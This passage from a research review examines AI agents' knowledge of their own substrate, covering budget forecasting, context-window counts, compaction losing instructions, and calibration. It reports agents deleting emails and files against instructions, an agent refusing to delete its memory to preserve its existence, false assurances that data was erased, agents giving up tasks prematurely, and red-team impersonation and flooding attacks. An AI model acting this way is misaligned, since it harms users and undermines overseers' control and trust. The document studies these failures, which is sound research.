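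Models that were better at the task weren't much better at forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.35, so one explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. They give this figure in one place for ranges that contained the true cost, and in another for judgements of feasibility. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9 per cent of the bugs, and its ranges contained the true cost 30.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant fixed 57.8 per cent, but its ranges contained the true cost 44.3 per cent of the time. It still scored lower than Opus overall on its ranges, probably because they were wide.

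The cost of fixing a bug depends on the agent's habits as well as the bug, so even a perfect understanding of the bug isn't enough to predict the bill. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 took 12 turns on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 37 and Qwen3-235B took 63.

Simple arithmetic can do some of this forecasting. Lin and colleagues compared the models' warehouse forecasts with a straight-line projection, which assumes that the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. An agent that has spent $300 in three of its twelve turns would be projected to need another $900. The models usually predicted storage space better than the projection did, especially early on, but the projection was often as good for money. A harness could calculate the projection without the model, at least when the number of turns is known in advance, which it isn't for a bug fix.

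#### Stopping early

Even poor forecasts can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run when the model first rated the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also wrongly rated tasks impossible most often, in 6.6 per cent of its estimates during runs that went on to succeed. On Search-R1, the rule would have saved almost nothing because most runs ended before the model rated the task impossible.

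Whether such a rule pays depends on what a success is worth. If 40 of 100 tasks fail at a cost of one dollar each, a rule that halves that cost but loses three successes saves $20, so it pays only if a success is worth less than about $7. A company that values a fixed bug at $50 would do better without the rule. The measured savings also come from replaying recorded runs, and an agent making forecasts as it worked would spend some extra tokens on them.

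Training improves the yes-or-no forecast much more than the range. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from Sokoban, and its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its ranges contained the true amount 10.5 per cent of the time before training, and 47 per cent after further training by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, with the model calling everything impossible or giving answers in an invalid format. In the warehouse, the same model's ranges for money contained the true amount 78.5 per cent of the time after training. But in three tests on an environment that a model had not trained on, it scored only 17 to 36 per cent of what it had scored in its own.

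### Training an agent to keep to its budget

An agent may have an accurate count of its remaining budget and still ignore it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out a person's requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. After every turn, the agent received its total and remaining budget in plain words. With a budget of 36 turns, the untrained larger model completed 37 per cent of its tasks within budget, and the smaller one 19 per cent.

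Some of that is just inability to do the tasks. For a fairer test of budgeting, Lamb and colleagues trained a copy that was also shown its budget at every turn but was rewarded only for task success, even if it overspent. It got better at the tasks, but it spent roughly the same amount whether its budget was large or small, and often went over.

They then trained further copies with ten different reward rules that did take the budget into account. The table shows how five of the rules would score an agent with a budget of ten turns. All five give 1 for a success within budget and 0 for a failure within budget. The last column shows how far, on average, each rule fell short of the best rule at each budget, in percentage points of tasks completed within budget.

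| Rule used in training | Success in 12 turns | Failure in 12 turns | Average gap to the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the limit | not reached, 0 | not reached, 0 | 7.6 |
| Let it run on, but give no reward | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Let it run on, and subtract a full point | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Penalty that grows smoothly with the overrun | 0.80 | −0.20 | 3.8 |
| Penalty for how often and how far it overruns | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.9 |

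Neither of the first two rules rewards work done after the limit, but the second did better. When a run continues past the limit, the steps it took there become part of the training data and the model can learn to avoid them, whereas cutting the run off leaves those steps out. Agents trained with a full point subtracted generally kept to their budgets most reliably but completed fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty made them hesitate near the limit.

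Besides stopping sooner, the larger model trained on the budget made more app requests per turn when the budget was tight, about 1.9 with ten turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The copy trained only on success made about one request per turn whatever its budget. Agents trained on the budget also used more of their budget on hard tasks than on easy ones. They coped with budget sizes not used in training and kept much of their advantage on a separate set of assistant tasks involving email and calendars.

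Liu and colleagues got an improvement from the display alone, but Lamb and colleagues found it far from enough. The most likely reason is model size, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are far more capable than a 9-billion-parameter model. The evidence for training is also limited to one model family in simulated environments, mostly with a single training run per rule, and each agent managed only one resource at a time. No agent kept to its budget every time, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs a cutoff outside the agent.

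Developers of larger models already do something similar. Lamb and colleagues report that the makers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trained a separate version for each of several effort levels, penalized each version for exceeding its level, and then combined the versions into one model.

### The token count in Claude's context window

Anthropic tried the displayed count in a commercial product in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calls the feature context awareness. In documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared a model without this information to a contestant "in a cooking show without a clock" and wrote that it had trained Claude to use the count and to persist with a task until the end.

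Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had early access to the model. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model raised Devin's planning performance by 18 per cent and its score on complete tasks by 12 per cent. These gains come from the whole model, and nobody has published how much of them came from the count.

Cognition also found that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the end of its context window (Fortune, 2025). Sometimes it cut corners or left a task unfinished when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". The model regularly underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave its wrong estimates as precise figures.

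One possible reason the model misjudges its remaining context despite having an exact count is that the count arrives only after a tool call, so the model has to guess during long stretches of writing. *The model that learned to worry*, a newsletter article by fischerafael, describes how Cognition switched on a context window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000. The model stopped rushing because it appeared to have plenty of room left. Cognition got better work from the model by making its information about its own substrate less accurate.

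#### Giving up with room to spare

The same behaviour occurs in models that have no running count. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks take at least 4,095. All the solutions fitted within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then checked each model's reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

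Claude Sonnet 3.7, which receives no count, made such statements in 73 per cent of its failures, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, which does receive one. Sonnet 3.7's result shows that a model can give up for lack of room without being shown a number. The difference between the two models is not evidence that the count helps, because they differ in many other ways.

Runs with these statements were 15 percentage points less accurate than other runs by the same model on puzzles of the same size. Their correct answers were 54 per cent longer. Igbinedion and colleagues trace the problem to bad estimates. After each run, they asked the model how many tokens its answer had taken. Models that had expressed concern about length overestimated by about 24 per cent, and the others underestimated by 19 per cent, the same direction of error that Lin and colleagues found. But an estimate made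 after the run can't show what caused the model to give up during it.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no worry about length. Its accuracy on five-disk puzzles rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent, while that of a control model trained on all correct solutions, including those with such worry, fell to 46.7 per cent. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of worry dropped from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, or from one puzzle in thirty to two. Most of the seven-disk runs that the original model abandoned would probably have failed anyway, and the trained model sometimes wrote tens of thousands of tokens before failing. Judged by the value of further computation, stopping early was therefore often sensible on these puzzles, although it was wasteful on the easier ones.

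#### From a count of the window to a budget for the task

Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early, and first dealt with this by making the harness clear the context window and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, and Anthropic described the resets as "dead weight". Opus 4.5 may simply have been a better model, but it also apparently had no count of its remaining tokens to react to, since the documentation from the Opus 4.6 period lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as context-aware.

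Later versions of the documentation reduced the role of the count. A version from the time of Claude Sonnet 5 still listed that model and Sonnet 4.6 as context-aware, but Anthropic added that newer models did not receive the inserted lines. The current version removes both models from the list. Two models remain, and Anthropic has deprecated one of them, Sonnet 4.5, on its own platforms. The documentation does not explain the change. Context anxiety may have contributed, but so may million-token windows and automatic compaction, which make the end of the window less important.

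For many newer models, developers can instead set a task budget, which Anthropic introduced in public beta with Claude Opus 4.7. The countdown covers the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results, but not the text that the harness resends. In Anthropic's security-audit example, three requests use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, leaving 81,000.

The count in Sonnet 4.5 described a real limit of the model's substrate, whereas a task budget is a figure the developer chooses. A model with a million-token window may work to a budget of 64,000 tokens without any information about the window. The model also depends on other software to keep the figure correct. If the developer's program replaces part of the conversation with a summary, it has to send the server the remaining budget, or the countdown won't include the tokens the model used earlier.

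Claude may exceed a task budget to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt than to finish. The enforced limit is a separate cap on the length of each response. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, and task budgets don't work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Developers also choose an effort level, which controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5 can gather more information and deliberate longer than a routine task needs at higher effort levels. It recommends lowering the setting when a task takes longer than necessary, which leaves the developer to judge whether more reasoning is worthwhile.

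Someone also has to estimate how many tokens a task will need. For task budgets, Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of tasks without a budget, record the tokens used, and start with the 99th percentile, the amount that was enough for 99 per cent of the tasks. They can then adjust from there. This method uses the model's past token use instead of its own forecast, which avoids the optimism that Lin and colleagues found. But it gives simple and difficult tasks the same budget, so the model still has to judge how much of that budget to use on each task.

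## Protecting its own memory and running process

A coding agent works on the same computer as some of the software it runs on. Its memory files sit next to the files it edits, and the program that carries out its commands is one of many it can stop. If the agent doesn't recognize one of these as its own, it can damage its substrate during ordinary work.

### Stopping the program that runs it

An operating system gives every running program, or process, a name and an ID number. Programs written in JavaScript usually appear as "node", after the software that runs them. Test web servers often have that name, and so does Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. A programmer can clear away old test servers by stopping every process named "node", but if Copilot CLI did this, it would also stop itself.

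A bug report describes a Copilot CLI agent that stopped every "node" and "dotnet" process started in the past three hours, including the one running Copilot CLI. Its next two tool calls returned only a notice that the tool or an earlier one had been interrupted. According to the report, which is in the first person and seems to be the agent's own account, this looked like an unreliable tool. The agent worked out what it had done only after the user asked whether it was still there. It had already made the same mistake on an earlier turn and received the same notice.

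Copilot's standing instructions prohibited stopping processes by name. The command arguably followed this rule literally, since it selected processes by name but stopped each one by its ID number. The rule didn't protect Copilot, because Copilot didn't check which of those IDs was its own.

A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, reported a similar failure in a one- or two-line forum post. A command to stop "node" had crashed the editor, along with the agent.

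Neither case is the anvil problem in its original form, because AIXI could never have reached the right explanation, whereas Copilot's agent did once the user's question gave it a reason to look. The model had probably learned in training that Copilot CLI runs on Node, and it could have looked up its own process before stopping anything. People make similar mistakes, such as switching off the power to change a light fitting and losing an unsaved document on a computer in the same room.

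The damage was also less severe than in the anvil example. The language model in such a product normally runs on a remote server, which a command on the user's machine can't reach. Copilot's agent lost the local program that ran its tools, but the conversation survived. The Antigravity user lost the entire editor, which is closer to the anvil example, but the post doesn't show the model's instructions or whether the model repeated the mistake.

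The repetition in the Copilot case is a closer parallel. Like an AIXI that mistakes an electrode's action for its own, Copilot's agent apparently learned nothing about itself from the first accident, because an unreliable tool could also reasonably explain the record. In zhaoxi2000's *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that the agent hung after stopping some local servers. The reply blamed a known fault in which stopped processes delay the signal that a command has finished. The two cases may look much alike to an agent, although Cursor's agent had not stopped itself.

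These reports show that agents make this mistake, but not how often. A harness could also block attempts to stop its own process, whatever information the model has.

### Six agents on real machines

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report a larger set of incidents in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a long-term memory. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Each could run any command and edit any file in its workspace, including its memory and operating instructions.

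Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. Shapira and colleagues had removed OpenClaw's usual restrictions and ignored its advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and said they did not estimate how often.

#### The email client

A researcher asked Ash, one of the Kimi agents, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash looked for other ways and proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, ran the reset and said the secret was gone.

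Ash had deleted only its own email client. The message was still on the email provider's server, where Ash's owner found it. Ash could no longer read or send email, and its owner had to reinstall the client by hand.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Ash did not consider that its owner would also lose the use of the email client. It knew the step was drastic, since it asked first. But it apparently didn't know that the client only gave access to a mailbox stored elsewhere, so it gave up a capability and gained nothing. It didn't check the mailbox afterwards.

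#### Deleting its own memory

Ash had also published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and its daily logs. It first offered to delete the entire memory file, then refused, saying this would end its existence as a coherent agent. It agreed to leave the Discord server, though only an administrator could remove it. It also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it.

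After assuring the researcher that the record was gone, Ash acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew who the researcher was. The names were no longer in its files, but they were still in its context window, which included the conversation in which it had deleted them. Like Copilot's agent, Ash had the relevant knowledge about itself but used it too late, explaining the difference correctly only after a second researcher caught the inconsistency.

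This evidence cuts both ways. Ash damaged part of its memory under pressure that should not have moved it, but it also recognised the memory file as something it depended on and protected it. (The same recognition could support resistance to a legitimate deletion.)

Ash did lose all its memory files on another occasion, for a different reason. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel. In the old channel, Ash had detected the impersonation by comparing user IDs. In the new one, it had no record of its earlier suspicions, and it followed the researcher's order to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings. An agent may be right to erase its memory when its owner orders it to, but Ash was mistaken about who was giving the order.

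#### Processes with no end

A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether the file went stale. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Both programs were infinite loops with nothing to stop them. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources, compete for the same files and be hard to shut down. But it left the two existing loops running and offered to build a larger version.

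Of all the incidents, this one most clearly shows the difference between knowing something in general and applying it, because Ash stated the general point but didn't apply it to the processes it had just started. Agents didn't always fail in this way. Given a simpler request to watch for changed files, Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that nothing was changing and stopped. When researchers had Ash and another agent, Flux, reply to each other's messages, the two continued for about an hour and then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux also mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

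#### What the researchers mean by a missing self-model

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents have "no self-model". They use the term to mean what an agent needs to recognise that a task exceeds its competence and to hand it to its owner in time, which is more specific than knowing what hardware it runs on. They borrow a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, on which an agent at level 2 carries out well-defined subtasks and one at level 3 also notices when a task exceeds its competence. They place their agents' understanding at level 2 and their actions, such as installing software and rewriting their own configuration, at level 4.

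They infer that the agents had no concept of their own resource limits, citing the endless background processes and a case in which two agents kept adding to a memory file for a stranger. The stranger then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working. The inference seems too strong for this case, since the attachments would have filled the server whatever the agents understood about storage. But the agents could have warned their owner and did not.

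The incidents show that an agent can have accurate information about parts of its substrate and fail to use it when it acts. They don't show that a better self-model would have prevented the damage, because Ash might have understood exactly how its email worked and still have given in to a persistent stranger.

Mira, one of the Claude agents, made a mistake with its memory that is easy to overlook. After another agent warned it about a researcher's requests, Mira said it had learned a lesson and would refuse those requests in future. Shapira and colleagues could not find this policy in Mira's memory files. If the policy was only in the context window, Mira would lose it once that text was gone.

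### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove a user's instructions, since it replaces the conversation containing them with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction that isn't saved elsewhere, the agent continues without it and has no sign that it is missing.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails in bulk and carried on while she sent four messages in four minutes, three telling it to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to end the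 process on its host computer.

This explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain of all of it. When another user suggested that a different instruction had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The loss of an old instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored new ones. Perhaps the harness did not pass her messages to the model during a run.

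#### Repeating the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and asked it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything.

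In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (about 37 per cent).

In a further test, the user restated the rule right after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This is probably because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

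Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions of various kinds in long conversations, using several compaction methods. On average, 17 per cent of the instructions survived. This average probably exaggerates the danger in an ordinary session, because they built some of the conversations by joining more than a hundred unrelated chats and put the instruction in the first one, where even a good summariser might well treat it as out of date. In one set of conversations, around 90 per cent of the instructions survived at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000. Joining chats does not explain all of the loss, since no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints taken from real software bug reports.

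#### Who writes the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. No model broke a rule while it was in their context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. For 81 of these episodes, three other models judged whether the summary still contained the rule. By majority vote, it did in 18, and the agent broke the rule in none of those. In the other 63, the agent broke it 40 per cent of the time.

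Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM appeared to be a careful agent, but with DeepSeek's summary it broke the rule in about half the episodes. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, not the agent. The summariser clearly matters more, but the agent matters too, since the top row ranges from 33 to 93 per cent.

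Agents mostly lost rules they could know only from their context. Violations of five arbitrary company rules rose from zero to 50 per cent, while violations of four safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, rose by only 6 percentage points because models have learned in training to refuse such requests anyway. The effect also depends on how short the summary has to be. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Chen deliberately used tight limits in the main experiment, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for commercial agents.

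#### Long tasks with stronger models

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) studied agents on jobs that take hours. In one, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out doesn't come back. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, because models that compact more often contribute more of the later summaries.

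Claude Opus 4.6 left an average of 0.51 of the three rules out of each summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the omissions can't be what prompted them.

All this had little effect on how well the agents did their jobs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on one benchmark, where agents try to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. There were only a few tasks, each run twice, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

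Salle and colleagues attribute the difference between progress and rules to where each is stored. An agent that forgets the code it wrote can reread it from disk, but a rule the user typed once is only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81 per cent of the constraints overall. It lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

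An agent with a good model of its own memory would first copy whatever it could not recover later. The models in these experiments did nearly the opposite, although they may just have summarised badly rather than failed to represent where their memory is. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules.

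In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This did not raise any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible reason is that an agent has no reason to look for missing information unless it suspects that something is missing.

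### Whether agents notice that their memory has changed

Compaction loses text, but an agent's own note-taking can also make its memory false. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after a series of conversations. With both of the language models tested, the agents had recorded as confirmed 86 to 100 per cent of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted. For example, if an agent suggests meeting on Tuesday and the user doesn't answer, the agent may record the meeting as agreed. Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this text can reappear as the agent's own experience.

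Researchers have tested whether models notice such changes mainly by altering text in the context window, not files in long-term memory. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by changing their output as they answered simple questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. This is a small-scale form of action corruption, since the text now contains a word the model did not choose.

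All 19 models became less certain about what to write next, so the change had affected their calculations. But fewer than one reply in a thousand said that a word had been substituted. Between 1 and 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place. Those that gave a reason usually gave an innocent one, such as a typing error, a mistake in the user's question or the model's attempt to be playful. The test was hard because the software also altered the models' attempts to explain, and the largest model had only 72 billion parameters. Even so, the result shows that a model can carry a signal of interference without using it to explain what happened. Wyeth's modified AIXI learns about its hardware from this kind of mismatch between the action it would have chosen and what followed.

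In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning texts that four open models had written and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be right half the time. The models did no better than guessing unless they were warned that somebody might have edited the text. Even with the warning, they did only modestly better, and on two of the three sets of questions most results were indistinguishable from guessing even when the second half of the reasoning had been removed. They were also about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for general oddities rather than comparing the text with anything they knew about themselves.

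*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found evidence of a real comparison in one model, Llama-3.1-70B. When researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer and asked it whether anyone had done so, it could often tell. It stopped flagging the planted opening when they replaced the internal values it had computed while reading the question with values from a different question that the opening would have suited. They could also make it report a planted opening when there was none. So the model was apparently checking the text against what it had been about to write.

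Stronger models may do better at this. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models notice when someone else's text is inserted into their responses. Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that went against its preferences in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. In *Prefill awareness*, an earlier summary of this work, Africa, Souly and colleagues described the ability as inconsistent and shallow, and wrote that models rarely mention tampering unprompted.

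An omission is much harder to find than an insertion. Napa and colleagues told the models that somebody had changed one step and asked which one. On one set of questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time. For a deleted step, the figure was in the low single digits. Compaction mostly produces omissions, and it also removes the original text, so the agent can't check the summary against it. Orseau and Ring's undetectable tampering also worked mainly by deletion. A summary that omits the rule against deleting emails reads like a normal summary of a job that never had such a rule.

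## Planning around its own errors

Even without tampering or lost text, an agent may misread a requirement, type into the wrong box or write code that fails on an unusual input. An agent that knows roughly how often it makes such mistakes can turn down jobs it would probably fail, check its work at sensible intervals and ask for help when a mistake would be serious. How well it does this depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted success rate matches its actual one.

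Suppose a finished task is worth 10, a botched one costs 10, and a person can guarantee success for a fee of 4. Asking for help is worth 6. Going ahead alone is worth 20p − 10, where p is the agent's chance of success, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.8. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time but believes it succeeds 90 per cent of the time will go ahead alone, expecting to gain 8 but gaining only 2 on average.

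### How often to check

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, concerns checking. Each step of a long job fails 1 per cent of the time. A check costs as much as five steps and always finds a failure, and the agent then redoes every step since the last check. If it checks after every k steps, then

cost per useful step = (k + 5) / (k × 0.99^k)

Each attempt at a block of k useful steps takes k + 5 steps' worth of effort and succeeds with probability 0.99^k. Dividing the effort by that probability gives the average including repeats, and dividing again by k gives the average per useful step. Frequent checks take up effort, but infrequent checks mean more repeats, so this average is lowest near k = 20, at about 1.53.

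An agent that believes its error rate is 0.1 per cent puts 0.999 into the formula instead of 0.99 and checks every 68 steps. It expects each useful step to take 1.15 steps of work, but about half its blocks fail and the true figure is about 2.13, which is 39 per cent more than necessary. An agent that puts its error rate at 10 per cent does almost as badly, checking every five steps and needing 2.10 steps of work per useful step. A rough self-estimate is enough here, because being wrong by a factor of two in either direction adds only about 3 per cent. The overconfident agent could discover its mistake by counting its failed blocks, since it expected only about 7 per cent of them to fail.

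An agent needs only its average error rate to decide how often to check its work, but to decide which tasks to take, it must also identify the ones it is likely to fail. Researchers call this ability discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 35 per cent of its tasks and predicts a 35 per cent chance of success for every one of them is perfectly calibrated on average, but its predictions are useless for choosing between tasks.

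### Predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both abilities in three experiments. In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python coding tasks and asked for the probability of solving each in a single attempt. The instructions warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Separately, the models attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

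Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish better between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

#### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in sequence and decided whether to accept each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success. After each job, it learned the result and its total profit, and all of this stayed in its context window.

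Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the odds on each contract were even. Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average. A model that predicted its own results perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer.

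GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit, despite instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started similarly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet profited by becoming more selective, although it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose half of the contracts an agent is offered are solvable, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it used to accept everything and now accepts 70 per cent of the solvable contracts and 30 per cent of the unsolvable ones, it earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, or 20 cents per offer. It could already have ranked the tasks this way when it accepted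 everything.

Barkan and colleagues' main finding is that the models decided roughly rationally given their beliefs. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a cutoff such that the model accepted contracts when its estimate was above it and declined them otherwise. These cutoffs predicted almost all the decisions and implied that the models wanted more money and disliked risk. But the models' beliefs were too optimistic. Even after failing about half their contracts, they predicted success more than half the time. Their dislike of risk partly made up for this by leading them to refuse some contracts that they expected to be profitable.

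This test of rationality is fairly lenient because Barkan and colleagues fitted the cutoffs to the same decisions it evaluates. The experiment also can't separate self-knowledge from knowledge of the tasks. Every model had solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, so a model could have chosen well by judging which tasks were hard for language models in general.

#### Forecasts during a task

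The third experiment followed ten model set-ups through 499 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. After each of up to 70 tool calls, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the bug.

Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each bug, but most models' estimates didn't. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on bugs they would fix, which made their estimates better at separating those bugs from the ones they would not fix. It then rose slowly on the bugs they would not fix, and by the later steps the estimates separated the two groups less well than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at separating them as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

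*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder coding tasks and newer models. For each of 100 tasks, one copy of a model wrote the code and another copy estimated how likely it was to work. The second copy could read the project's existing code and made separate estimates before the work began, partway through and after the new code was finished. In another version, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above the true success rate.

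| Model | True success rate | Before starting | A quarter through | Three quarters through | Finished code | Finished code, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +32 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +65 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +31 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77 per cent success rate for its finished code, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. Before starting, it had predicted 99 per cent on average, so its estimates could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

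The estimates fell during the work by about the same amount on runs that would succeed and runs that would fail, so the drop is little evidence of growing self-knowledge. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude's confidence had risen during the work. One possible reason for the difference is that Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy judge the work and told it to consider signs of confusion.

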